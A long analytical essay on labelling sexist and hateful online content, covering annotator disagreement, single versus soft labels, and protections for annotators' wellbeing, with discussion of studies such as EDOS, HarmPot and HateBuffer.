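One person sorted 245 of the misclassified comments by topic. GPT-5.6 Terra alone raised 89 of the false alarms. Of these 89, 35 were religious advice or instructions about modesty, such as a comment telling another woman that Muslim women must wear the hijab, and 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. All three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 comments on religion or modesty "not sexist".

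The trained models had the opposite problem. They missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught, including 21 longer comments that contained a sexist generalisation and 20 comments about women's proper role. In one, the writer agreed with a speaker, mentioned being a pharmacist, and then claimed that unmarried and divorced women take most psychiatric medication. All three annotators called it sexist.

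A platform that used GPT-5.6 Terra would risk removing ordinary religious conversation, while one that used AraBERT would leave up more of the subtle sexism. Using GPT-5.6 Terra would also favour the stricter annotators' judgments. Its labels matched those of the two stricter Moroccan annotators 83% to 85% of the time, but those of the lenient one only 73% of the time. The trained models' labels matched those of all three about equally often.

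Every model was also wrong more often when annotators disagreed. GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained models went against the majority on 30% to 45% of contested comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. But by definition, one in three annotators also goes against the majority on any contested comment. The sorted errors included 19 insulting generalisations about women that the majority had called "not sexist". In 14 of these, one annotator had called the comment sexist, so a model was marked wrong for giving the same label as that annotator.

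### The argument against choosing one label

Critics of adjudication and majority voting can put their case like this:

1. Attentive annotators who have read the same definition disagree about many posts.
2. Their disagreements follow identity and belief.
3. A single label therefore tends to favour the group with the most votes, or the group the expert belongs to.
4. Developers train and test software as if that label were correct.
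5. So the software applies one group's view of abuse to everyone.

MuDAS supports the first premise well, since its annotators got nearly every clear case right but still disagreed on a third of the comments. The fourth premise describes how most of the field works, and it affects which software ranks highest. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that the team that came first against majority labels in EXIST 2023 came 14th to 16th when the organisers scored systems against the spread of votes.

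The second premise is the weakest. Sap and colleagues' findings support it for race, and Bazaid and Zubiaga describe an earlier Arabic dataset in which three annotators who differed in gender and religious belief judged misogyny in systematically different ways. But with only three people, it is hard to separate religion from personality. The larger EXIST data point towards individual differences. So do the results of a study of crowdworkers from 50 countries, cited by Hettiachchi and colleagues, in which ratings of hatefulness differed between countries but more between individuals. In EDOS, all 19 annotators identified as women and still disagreed on about a fifth of the posts.

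If the second premise is false, the conclusion about groups does not follow, but a weaker objection still applies. A single label removes a view that a reasonable person held, whether or not that person belonged to an overlooked group.

The usual reply is that a platform must apply one rule, because it has to either remove a comment or leave it up, and users are entitled to expect the same treatment for the same words. This is a good argument for having one rule when the platform makes its decision, but a team that keeps every annotator's answer can wait until then to choose the rule, as Petrak and Krenn's project showed. A platform could train a model on vote shares and hide only the posts that the model predicts at least 80% of people would call abusive. That threshold is a policy choice, and a platform that uses vote shares has to make it openly. This works only if the annotators resemble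 the people whose views matter and many more than three of them label each post.

Another reply is that some disagreement is error. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. The overlapping types in EDOS probably cause some disagreement too. Khan and colleagues found no threat of harm in the test posts for which all three annotators chose the same type. It seems unlikely that the women's identities or beliefs divided them so thoroughly over threats.

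A project that keeps every answer as a valid perspective will also keep slips and misreadings. Asking annotators to explain their labels can help separate these mistakes from real disagreement. For one dataset in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, four annotators wrote a reason for each label and later judged whether each reason was valid. A label that its own annotator no longer defends is probably a mistake. This method would be hard on annotators of abusive content, because they would have to go through the material a second time.

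The most practical reply is to release the annotators' individual labels with the gold label, as Kirk and colleagues did with EDOS. This requires no extra reading. People who need a single rule can use the gold label, while others study the individual labels. I think this answers most of the objection for prescriptive projects, because an expert's ruling does less damage if anyone can see that two of the three annotators disagreed with it. It isn't enough for descriptive projects, where a gold label misrepresents what the project set out to measure. Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction and call a single label counterproductive for descriptive projects.

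Releasing the answers shows how often annotators disagreed, but not who they were. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of 135 datasets report no annotator demographics. Small teams have a good reason to leave these details out. If a dataset lists the age, religion and politics of each of three annotators, their colleagues could probably work out who gave which answer.

### Recruiting only the people whom abuse targets

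Some projects try to settle whose view should count before labelling starts, by hiring only members of the group that the abuse targets, as EDOS did when it hired only women. There is little evidence that this improves labels for sexism. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' study, women's labels matched the expert's about as often as men's did in both tasks. Women called more tweets hateful than men did in the yes/no task (42% against 31%), but there was no significant difference in the category task, which came with fuller guidance. The researchers also cite a German study in which 40 women and 40 men judged 400 statements about women. The two groups gave consistent judgements, particularly about extreme misogyny.

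None of this tests the strongest reason for hiring annotators from targeted groups, which is that they recognise insults that are coded or unfamiliar to other people. To test that, a study would need to use posts containing such insults and compare the annotators' labels with what the writers meant. The findings on race also suggest that annotators' group membership could matter more for labelling racism than it seems to for labelling sexism. Even if it does, a project that wants to avoid annotators with racist beliefs might do better to ask about those beliefs than to infer them from identity.

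Hiring only targets also changes who carries the exposure. EDOS and EXIST 2023 needed almost the same number of readings:

| | EDOS | EXIST 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 20,000 | 10,034 |
| People per post | 3 | 6 |
| Total readings | 60,000 | about 60,200 |
| Annotators | 19 | 1,065 |
| Average readings per annotator | about 3,160 | about 57 |
| Readings by women | All | About half, if the panels were balanced |

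In EDOS, women did all of the reading, and every sexist post they read was about women. If a mixed team had split the same work equally between women and men, women would have read about 30,000 fewer posts. None of these studies measured whether reading abuse of one's own group does more harm than reading abuse of others.

A project could use targets' knowledge without making them do all the reading. Targets could write the guidelines, compile the coded terms and review a sample of the finished labels, including unanimous ones, while a mixed team reads most of the posts.

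## What projects report doing to protect annotators

Whoever reads the posts, the project team has to decide how much each person reads in a day and what happens if the reading starts to upset them. In 2019, Bertie Vidgen and five co-authors released a checklist to help research teams with these decisions. Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate*, list four of its precautions: explain the social purpose of the research, label for no more than three hours a day, take regular breaks, and hold several meetings where problems or distress can come up. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that develops software for handling text.)

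The time limit and the breaks should reduce fatigue and interrupt long runs of abuse. Knowing the purpose of the work may make the reading feel more worthwhile. Meetings give the team a chance to notice distress that an annotator wouldn't have raised on their own.

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) sets out five steps to take before, during and after reading harmful text. Vidgen co-wrote this guidance too, and its first author, Hannah Rose Kirk, also led EDOS.

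| Step | What the team does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Explains the aims and likely risks, shares out the reading, and includes someone with experience or studies earlier projects closely | People agree to work they don't understand, or one person reads everything alone |
| Check in | Talks often, and offers both individual and anonymous ways to give feedback | Nobody notices that an annotator is struggling |
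| Limit | Uses methods that need fewer labels, and gives programmers dummy text while they build the software | People read abuse that the project didn't need them to read |
| Support | Provides counselling, or refers people to existing services | Distress lasts, or people hide it because of stigma |
| Debrief | Explains the expected impact of the research and discusses unexpected problems | Annotators never learn what their work achieved, and the next project repeats the same mistakes |

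Kirk and colleagues state some of these aims and leave others implicit.

Support is probably the hardest step to afford. Kirk and colleagues accept that in-house counselling may cost too much for an average research lab, and suggest referring annotators to a university or company service, or at least to free public resources. A university service may be a good substitute for students, but freelancers and crowdworkers usually can't use one, so they could end up with only a list of links.

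The guidance compares harmful text to the poisonous gases and radioactive substances that chemists handle under safety protocols. The comparison is useful only up to a point, because radiation limits draw on decades of research into how much harms people, and nobody has comparable figures for sexist posts. Kirk and colleagues based their advice on a few typical workflows they knew about, not on a survey of how people work. They acknowledge that, as well-resourced researchers at Western institutions, they can't claim to represent annotators who are often underpaid. Their five steps are sensible advice from experienced people, but the paper includes no test of whether they work.

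### Daily and weekly limits

Three projects applied this kind of advice differently. *HarmPot* (2024) labelled Indian social media posts for their potential to cause offline violence. *STEMTOX* (Swain, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) labelled memes as toxic or normal, then sorted the toxic ones into three types. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) studied "fear speech" about Muslims in Indian WhatsApp groups. Fear speech tries to make readers afraid of a religious or ethnic group.

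| | *HarmPot* | Swain and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Social media posts, with detailed labels | Memes | WhatsApp posts of about 470 words on average |
| Limit | 200 texts a week | 50 memes a day | No maximum stated; batches grew from 100 posts to 500 |
| Breaks | Not stated | Not stated | Regular breaks, and not all in one sitting |
| Meetings | Compulsory weekly session for "venting out" | 15-minute wellbeing session every day | Regular meetings |
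| Counselling | Available | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reason for the number | Not stated | Not stated | Annotators had become familiar with the task |

The numbers are hard to compare because a "post" can be anything from a one-line meme to a long essay. A batch of 500 WhatsApp posts contains about 235,000 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it takes around 16 hours, or more than five days under the checklist's three-hour limit. Labelling 50 memes at 30 seconds each takes only 25 minutes. At that rate, an annotator could label 360 memes in three hours, so the checklist would allow about seven times as many a day as Swain and colleagues did.

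None of the three teams gives evidence that its number is safe. Saha and colleagues say their batches grew because annotators had become more skilled, but that doesn't mean the annotators could tolerate more. They also point out that no study had looked at how labelling fear speech affects annotators, so they had no findings to base a limit on. Bonaldi and colleagues support their three-hour limit only by citing the checklist.

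The WhatsApp paper and the meme paper set different limits, even though Animesh Mukherjee of the Indian Institute of Technology, Kharagpur, co-wrote both. The later project, on memes, set a daily maximum and held daily wellbeing sessions. Neither paper explains the change, but the lab may have become more cautious or may have considered memes harder to look at than text.

How much abuse annotators see under a daily limit also depends on how many of the posts are abusive. Swain and colleagues had three people label each of 6,300 memes, and 12 annotators shared the work equally, so each labelled 1,575. About 77% of the memes were toxic, so a day's limit of 50 included about 39 toxic ones. In the second stage, the same group labelled only the toxic memes, so all 50 were toxic.

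Labelling in two stages also roughly doubled each annotator's exposure to toxic memes, an increase that a daily limit doesn't show. Each annotator labelled about 2,430 toxic memes across both stages, assuming the second stage was also shared equally. If annotators had chosen between "normal" and the three toxic types in a single step, each would have labelled about 1,210. Swain and colleagues separated the decisions to reduce mistakes, and annotators did agree well in both stages (kappas of 0.75 and 0.79).

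Daily and weekly limits mainly spread the reading out. Each EDOS annotator labelled about 3,160 posts in two months. Under *HarmPot*'s limit of 200 a week, the same work would have taken 16 weeks, with just as much abuse to read. Slower reading may still be easier to bear because it leaves more time to recover, but it also exposes people to the material for twice as long. None of these three projects tested which matters more.

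### What a batch is for

Dividing the work into batches can limit how much annotators read before a pause, give them time to rest, and let the team correct its guidelines and check the labels. The pause is also a good time to ask annotators how they are.

*HarmPot* shows how much a small first batch can help improve the guidelines. Three annotators labelled each of about 500 texts, and their agreement on the potential for harm (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.25. The team merged overlapping categories, such as race, ethnicity and nationality, added some new ones and clarified the instructions. In the second round, agreement rose to 0.53. The final dataset has about 2,000 newly collected texts. Had the team released them all at once, it would have found the problem after about 6,000 readings instead of 1,500.

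A team still has to decide what to do with the labels from those first 1,500 readings, which were made under the old rules. Keeping them makes the dataset inconsistent, discarding them means annotators read the posts for little benefit, and asking for new labels means annotators have to read the same material again.

The work of relabelling depends on how much of a batch the new rule affects. Suppose the EDOS team had changed a rule after the first of four equal batches. Three people would already have read each of 5,000 posts, so relabelling them all would have added 15,000 readings, or 25% of the project's total. If the change had concerned only insults aimed at men, the team could have searched for those posts. If they made up 5% of the batch, relabelling them would have added 750 readings. Teams that expect to change their guidelines can prepare by asking annotators to note which rule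 they used on difficult posts.

Small batches suit most of these purposes, but large ones help a team meet deadlines. When Saha and colleagues increased the batch size from 100 posts to 500, annotators needed fewer handovers and could get on with the work. If the seven undergraduates shared the labelling equally, each read about 2,050 posts, which is about 20 batches of 100 but only four of 500. A team that checks on people between batches would therefore have far fewer chances to notice a problem as the number of posts each person had read grew. It could avoid this by keeping the meetings weekly, whatever the batch size.

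Assigning posts in batches doesn't guarantee rest, either. Annotators who finish early get a break only if the team holds back the next batch, and those who put the work off may read everything just before the deadline. An EDOS annotator had about 790 posts a fortnight, which would take between four and 13 hours at 20 seconds to a minute each. That is a light load when spread over two weeks, but a grim one if left to the last weekend. Saha and colleagues advised annotators not to do the labelling in one sitting, but a daily limit in the labelling software would have been more reliable.

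Quality control and welfare checks can also interfere with each other. Saha and colleagues went over some of the errors from each batch with annotators to keep their labels consistent. In the meme project, annotators raised confusing cases in the same daily meeting that included the wellbeing session. Combining the two saves time and ensures that the wellbeing session happens. But an annotator who has just heard about their mistakes may not want to tell the same supervisor that they find the work upsetting, especially if they hope to get more of it. This is a good reason to also offer an anonymous way to give feedback, as Kirk and colleagues advise.

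*HarmPot*'s weekly meeting is compulsory, so nobody has to admit to needing it, and a quiet annotator can't stop coming without anyone noticing. But people who would rather not talk about the posts have to spend more time on them. A team could require attendance and leave speaking optional.

### Skipping posts, warnings and pay

None of the three teams lists a right to skip posts among its safeguards. This seems an obvious protection, since an annotator may be able to read hundreds of sexist jokes but not a description of an assault that resembles their own experience. Allowing skips wouldn't necessarily add much work. In EDOS, 443 posts threatened or encouraged harm to women, which required 1,329 readings. If annotators had skipped one in ten of those readings, the team would have needed to reassign 133, or about seven per annotator.

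However, letting annotators skip posts could also change the labels. Kirk and colleagues cite a study in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did. If the people most disturbed by a threat skip it, those who label it will tend to be the people it bothers least, and they may also consider it less serious. A team that allows skipping should record who skipped what, and treat several skips of the same post as a possible sign of severity. Dropping skipped posts would be worse, because the dataset would lose some of its most extreme examples.

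The right to leave a project raises similar problems. Saha and colleagues recruited undergraduate volunteers through a departmental email list, and two PhD students supervised them. That makes it easy to meet and talk, but a student may find it awkward to drop out of a project run by people in their own department. Leaving is easier if the team pays for work already done and doesn't ask for a reason.

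Warnings matter most before people agree to take part. Applicants learn very little from "This task contains offensive content". After a pilot, the EDOS team could have told them to expect roughly 770 sexist posts over two months, including about 13 direct threats, which would have given them a real basis for deciding. During the work, annotators would quickly stop noticing a warning before every abusive post, and a person or program would first have to identify those posts. Kirk and colleagues recommend a clear warning before abusive examples in published papers. They note research suggesting that such warnings can reinforce harm, but judge that openness is probably worth the risk.

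How annotators are paid affects whether they can afford to use the protections a project offers. The EDOS team paid by the hour, so an annotator who paused after a distressing post didn't lose money, provided the pause counted as working time. Someone paid per post loses money with every break and every skipped post, and a daily limit also caps their earnings.

Swain and colleagues paid each annotator $40 for the first stage, which they describe as well above the minimum wage in the annotators' country. This comes to about 2.5 cents a meme, or $1.27 for a full day of 50 memes. At 30 seconds a meme, the labelling would take about 13 hours, for about $3 an hour. At 50 memes a day, the work would be spread over 32 days, and a daily 15-minute wellbeing session would add eight hours. If the $40 had to cover the sessions as well, the rate would fall to about $1.90 an hour. Paying separately for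 the sessions would show annotators that they are part of the job and keep them from becoming unpaid work.

### Why check-ins are harder with crowdworkers

The *HarmPot* team avoided crowdsourcing and outside annotation companies so that it could enforce its weekly limit and hold its meetings. By contrast, at least 13 of the 54 Arabic datasets reviewed in *Toxic language detection* (Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni, 2023) used crowdworkers.

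Kirk and colleagues warn that staying in touch with crowdworkers may be more complicated. A worker might label 50 posts in an evening and never return, so the team has no later contact in which to notice a change. The team often knows the worker only by an ID number. Workers also have reason to keep quiet if a client can reject their work or damage their rating.

Quality checks may even hide distress. Several of the Arabic projects secretly mixed posts with known answers into the task and removed workers who got too many wrong. A worker who rushes to finish because they are upset would look the same as a careless one, and the project would remove them without asking what was wrong.

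A team could end each task with an optional question about wellbeing and a link to support. This is easy to add, and answers can be anonymous, but it misses anyone who was too upset to finish. Asking partway through, and paying people who stop there, would reach more of them.

Crowdsourcing has one advantage for annotators' wellbeing, because it can divide the reading among many people. In EXIST 2023, each person labelled an average of 57 tweets. But each team knows only how much it assigned, not how much a worker reads in total. Someone who takes ten such tasks in a week reads about 570 posts, even though each team could truthfully report that it asked for very little. Only the crowdsourcing platform can add up a worker's tasks and set a limit per person.

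### How rarely papers describe protection

Most papers on labelled datasets give readers no way to judge how well annotators were protected. Bensalem and colleagues checked whether the 54 papers they reviewed mentioned emotional or financial support for annotators, and two mentioned emotional support. The other teams may have supported their annotators without reporting it. Some of the missing information concerns people who were heavily exposed to abusive content. In at least five of the 54 projects, one person labelled the entire dataset while others labelled only a sample to check agreement.

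Kirk and colleagues designed a reporting form, HarmCheck, to make these descriptions routine. Authors write a short statement under each of five headings:

- **Risk of harm protocol:** the risks, who faced them, and how the team protected the wellbeing of researchers and annotators.
- **Preview:** the content warnings in the paper.
- **Distance:** how the layout makes clear that abusive examples aren't the authors' own views.
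- **Disclaim:** corrections to any false claims the paper quotes (optional).
- **Respect:** how the authors protected the dignity and privacy of the people in the data.

Only the first heading covers annotators, and authors can complete it without giving any figures. The EDOS paper describes a messaging forum, a survey and a promised debrief, which would probably be enough, even though it doesn't report how much anyone read. Kirk and colleagues intended the form to encourage discussion, not to enforce compliance. A few figures would still make the form much more useful: the most posts any one person read, the share that were abusive, the hours worked, and how many annotators left early. A team can get nearly all of these from its labelling software in a few minutes.

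*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes that mental-health projects get approval from an ethics board before annotation begins, and that the approval cover annotators' wellbeing as well as data collection. The paper looks back on Zaghouani's 20 years of building Arabic language resources, including a dataset for detecting depression.

Ethics boards usually concentrate on the people a study is about, not on the annotators who help carry it out. In the WhatsApp project, an MIT ethics committee approved the data collection as exempt, but Saha and colleagues don't mention any review of the labelling, in which seven undergraduates read more than 1,100 fear speech messages between them. Extending Zaghouani's proposal to abusive content would make someone outside the team ask how the team had chosen its limits.

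Publishing details about annotators risks exposing them to harassment. Kirk and colleagues report that after Zeinert and colleagues released their Danish misogyny dataset, people sent the researchers abuse and published their private information, politicians attacked them publicly, and others complained to their funders. Those attacks targeted the researchers by name, but annotators could face the same if a paper thanks them by name or describes them too precisely. Teams can report how much content annotators read without revealing who they were.

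### Are simple precautions enough?

Bonaldi and colleagues write that taking simple precautions like those in the 2019 checklist "is enough to safeguard the annotators' mental health". The claim appears in an appendix on training annotators, and its only support is a citation of the checklist itself.

The survey provides no evidence that following the recommendation works. It covers 43 studies on counterspeech (replies that challenge abuse), which Bonaldi and colleagues selected because they presented datasets or software. The same appendix has a table of the training steps that seven of these studies used, but nothing comparable on how their annotators coped.

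To support the claim, researchers would need to measure annotators' wellbeing before and after the work, and ideally compare people who had the precautions with similar people who didn't. The absence of complaints in a typical project is weak evidence because the teams are so small. Even if all 12 annotators in the meme project had finished without any problems, the work could still harm one person in five. At a harm rate of 22%, a team of 12 would have about a 5% chance of seeing no cases (0.78¹²).

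Other guidance also goes further than the four precautions. The 2022 paper, which shares a co-author (Vidgen) with the checklist, recommends psychological support for people who work with harmful text. The *HarmPot* team arranged counselling too. Kirk and colleagues add that the effects of harmful text vary greatly from person to person, so no fixed set of precautions is likely to be enough for everyone.

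Explaining the purpose, taking breaks and holding meetings may well be enough for many annotators. A student who labels mildly sexist comments for 25 minutes a day, and who can talk to the team at any time, probably doesn't need much more. The claim is much less convincing for someone who spends three hours a day reading threats, which the checklist would also permit. All three measures take little effort, and teams have good reason to adopt them without waiting for proof that they work. But calling them "enough" may lead a team to see no need for counselling or for checking whether its annotators are all right.

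## Experiments on workload, breaks and softened text

To find out whether a precaution protects annotators, researchers need to give it to some people, withhold it from similar people, and compare how the two groups feel afterwards. A few teams have done this with hateful or distressing material, and their participants usually worked for an hour or less. Other researchers have tested whether people label the same post differently on another screen or another day. Both kinds of result matter when a team decides how to divide up the reading.

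### How the screen changes the answers

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 American crowdworkers and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the same task. Every version asked whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Each version used the same 3,000 tweets, with three people labelling each tweet, and nobody labelled more than 50.

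| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

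The one-screen version produced the fewest "yes" answers to both questions. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it takes the fewest clicks. Across the five versions, the share of hateful labels varied by 6.7 percentage points. A shift that large in EDOS would change about 1,340 labels, twice as many as the experts changed. The shift in EDOS would probably be smaller, though, because its annotators had more training and this experiment included many tweets that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

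Some gaps in the table deserve little weight. With two screens per tweet, asking about hate speech first raised the share of hateful labels by 1.4 points, which the paper reports as statistically significant. But the margin of error would be about 1.3 points even if all 18,000 or so answers were independent, and it is probably larger because 50 answers from one person are not independent. In a 2022 study by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues summarise, the same change raised the share by 7.3 points.

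The last two versions come closest to testing whether labels shift as a session goes on. People said "yes" less often to whichever question came second, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 points for hate speech. Classifiers also predicted the offensive-language labels from the second pass less well. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators may have been tired by then. But the annotators were also rereading tweets they had just judged on the other question, and the experiment can't separate fatigue from the influence of that first judgment. For example, someone who has decided that a tweet isn't hateful may be readier to call it inoffensive too.

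Annotators may also take shortcuts. Kern and colleagues cite research showing that people sometimes give false answers to make a survey shorter. The EDOS questions made this possible, because an annotator who answered "not sexist" didn't have to choose among four categories and 11 types. If tired annotators did this, "not sexist" answers would become more common towards the end of a session. A team could remove this incentive by asking the yes/no question about a whole batch before returning to the sexist posts. But annotators would then read those posts twice, which in EDOS would have meant about 770 extra readings per person.

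The effect on classifiers was fairly small. Kern and colleagues trained a separate model on the labels from each version and tested it on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on posts with and without the label, ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. Using language models as annotators doesn't avoid the problem. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven of them on the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs and found that their labels were reliable but sensitive to the design.

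### Labelling the same posts again

Annotators can also change their minds when nothing about the task has changed. The MuDAS annotators gave the same answer to 93.4% of repeated comments, but annotators on other projects may not be as consistent. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), crowdworkers labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labelled them again two to eight weeks later. All were native German speakers who also spoke English, and they read half the texts in each language. The 22 people who passed every attention check repeated only 74.5% of their labels (a kappa of 0.49).

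For half the texts, the second round used the other language, and annotators were slightly more consistent on those (77% against 72%), so language doesn't explain the changes. The minimal instructions are a more likely cause. Annotators had a one-sentence definition and two examples, and the researchers wanted their personal judgement. In an earlier project where experts labelled abuse under closer supervision, kappa for repeated labels was 0.89.

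Any two of these annotators disagreed on 35.8% of the texts, while a typical annotator disagreed with their own earlier label on 25.5%. If each person had a settled opinion but gave the opposite answer at random 15% of the time, they would change 25.5% of their labels (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), and two people with identical opinions would disagree equally often. Wavering could therefore account for about 70% of the disagreement between annotators here, whereas slips could explain less than a third of it in MuDAS. Soft labels from a project like this one reflect a good deal of indecision as well as differences of opinion.

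Consistency varied widely between annotators. The most consistent repeated 91.6% of their labels and the least consistent only 20%, far below the 50% expected from random clicking. The least consistent annotator had also recognised the plainly hateful examples used as attention checks, so they may have labelled nearly everything hateful in one round and almost nothing but those examples hateful in the other. Without this person, average consistency rises to about 77%.

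Annotators were most likely to change their own labels on texts that divided the group (self-agreement and agreement between annotators had a correlation of 0.62). An expert who adjudicates contested posts is therefore ruling on those where a person is most likely to give a different answer a month later. A team could ask its expert to rejudge a sample after a few weeks without seeing the first rulings. If many rulings change, the gold labels are less settled than they look. The majority label of all 22 annotators was steadier, staying the same for 88.4% of texts, but few projects can afford 22 readings per post.

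Researchers often leave these effects out of their analyses. *Who and What?* (2026), which studies how wording and annotators' characteristics affect offensive-language labels, doesn't account for batches, the order of posts or how consistently each annotator labels. Some apparent differences between annotators could therefore come from when and how they saw the posts.

### Arranging the order and the batches

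Giving each annotator a different random order protects the labels against drift. Suppose half of all annotators would call a borderline post sexist at the start of a session, but only 40% would at the end. If three annotators see the posts in the same order, a majority will call an early borderline post sexist 50% of the time and a late one 35% of the time. With a separate random order for each person, the figure is about 43% for any such post. A shared order also makes mistakes harder to catch, because three people who tire at the same point may all miss the same sexist post, and a post unanimously labelled "not sexist" never reaches an expert.

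Shuffling randomises the order of posts only within a batch, so a team should also draw each batch at random from the whole collection. If the EDOS team had released the Reddit posts first and the Gab posts last, a gradual change in annotators' standards would have looked like a difference between the two sites. Projects that use active learning can't draw batches at random, because a model chooses each batch.

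Teams can repeat posts instead. Suppose a team adds 25 posts from the first batch to each of three later batches. For an EDOS annotator, that would have meant 75 extra readings, or 2.4% more work, including about 18 readings of sexist posts. The margin of error for one person would be about 10 percentage points, small enough to detect a drastic change in their standards but not a slight drift. Across all 19 annotators, it would be two or three points.

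Random order has a small drawback for annotators because it sometimes produces runs of abuse. With 24% of posts sexist, someone who reads 3,160 in random order should expect about two runs of five or more sexist posts. A team could use a classifier's predictions to break up these runs, although the classifier would miss some of the subtle posts.

These experiments don't establish a safe batch length. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, "yes" answers became less frequent within 100 screens. If fatigue was the cause, it set in long before the 790 posts that an EDOS annotator had each fortnight. Short sessions may well help, but annotators still changed a quarter of their labels when Abercrombie and colleagues kept every session under 30 minutes.

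### Softening hateful comments

A team could also make the text milder instead of limiting how much people read. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) built software that does this and tested it on 80 people in South Korea. Participants acted as moderators for an invented news site and decided whether to keep or delete 100 real Korean comments, half of them hateful. They also rated how hateful each comment was.

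The researchers divided people into four groups of 20, balanced by age, gender and sensitivity to hate speech:

- The control group read the original comments, with the target highlighted and any offensive wording underlined.
- The second group read comments with a grey box over the target.
- The third group saw the target, but milder phrases replaced the offensive ones.
- The fourth group started with both changes and could click to see the original words.

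In one comment, "As expected, Korea's downfall is once again caused by women", the second group couldn't see the word "women". The third group read "embarrassing moment" instead of "downfall".

Participants filled in questionnaires about fatigue and mood before and after the task. The mood score is positive feelings minus negative feelings and ranges from −24 to 24.

| | Original text | Target hidden | Wording softened | Both, with option to reveal |
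|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood before | 12.0 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Mood after | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Fatigue before | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Fatigue after | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| Severity rating of hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Decisions that matched the dataset | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Harmless comments deleted (calculated) | 4% | 4% | 7% | 13% |
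| Minutes taken | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

Mood fell and fatigue rose in every group, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups on either measure. Yet many participants believed the changes had helped them. Of those who read softened wording, 75% agreed that it had protected their wellbeing, and 45% of those who couldn't see the targets said the same about having them hidden. Participants viewed the reveal buttons less favourably, with about a third saying the buttons protected their wellbeing and at least half saying they didn't.

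The lower severity ratings show that the rewriting made the comments seem milder, but not that it spared anyone distress. The favourable opinions are also hard to interpret, because each participant used only one version during the task and had to guess how they would have felt with another. Participants could probably also tell which answer the researchers hoped for.

The interviews did suggest that softened text might make annotators less likely to absorb the commenters' opinions, which the questionnaires weren't designed to measure. Some people worried about this as well as about feeling upset. After reading attacks on some baseball players, one member of the control group began to wonder whether the players had really done something wrong. A participant who read softened text had felt a similar pull from the unaltered comments in the recruitment form, but a weaker one during the task.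 A change in beliefs might take weeks to appear, and it could affect labels as well as annotators.

### What 80 people can and can't show

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. After the task, average mood was 0.75 points better in the hidden-target group than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.9 points worse to 5.4 points better. The control group's mood had fallen by 10 points, so hiding targets might have prevented about half of that fall, or done some harm. The effect on fatigue is even less certain. The hidden-target group ended 2.9 points less tired than the control group, with an interval from 8.1 points less to 2.4 points more. The control group's fatigue had risen by 6.5 points, so hiding targets might have prevented all of that rise.

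With 20 people per group, a comparison of two groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. That is roughly six points of mood, so a tool would have had to prevent more than half of the fall in mood for the study to have a good chance of detecting its effect. The fatigue gap was about 0.35 standard deviations, and reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 130 people per group.

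The results for softened wording are less encouraging. Both groups that read it ended in a slightly worse mood than the control group, and the intervals include a benefit of at most about three points. Participants spent about 16 seconds on each softened comment, compared with 11 on an original, partly because they were trying to work out what the original had said. Park and colleagues suggest that this extra time may have cancelled out the effect of the gentler language. For an EDOS annotator with 3,160 posts, the extra five seconds per post would add about four hours to a job of nine and a half hours.

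Hate speech probably didn't cause all of the fall in mood. No group rated only harmless comments, so nobody knows how people's mood would have changed after rating 100 of them. Everyone had also followed a one-minute meditation video just before the first questionnaire. It may have put them in an unusually good mood, which would have faded anyway.

The average participant was 24, and the researchers recruited partly through their university's online communities. Only 11 of the 80 had any experience as moderators. The session was also much shorter than a real job. Softened text that makes no difference in 20 minutes might matter after two months, or people might get used to decoding it and stop benefiting.

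The paper presents the higher share of hateful comments deleted as a small benefit of the tool. The difference between groups wasn't significant, and it may only mean that people became stricter. Half of the comments were harmless, so the share of those that each group deleted can be calculated from the published averages. The group that could reveal the original text deleted 13% of the harmless comments, compared with 4% in the control group. One participant who saw only softened text said she often imagined the worst case and deleted the comment.

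### Why text is harder to soften than images

The idea of altering the material came from work on images. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested altered images in a live review operation, with mood questionnaires before and after. Turning images grey improved reviewers' mood, but reviewers found fully blurred images difficult to work with. In 2020, Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease let moderators uncover parts of a blurred image as needed. Park and colleagues report that this reduced distress further.

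A moderator can often recognise a violent photograph without seeing the colour of the blood, which adds to the shock but not much to the decision. In hateful text, however, the meaning that causes the harm is also what the annotator has to judge. A participant in the group with reveal buttons explained that she had to check whom the comment about Korea's downfall blamed, because she wouldn't have considered it hate speech if it had blamed criminals instead of women.

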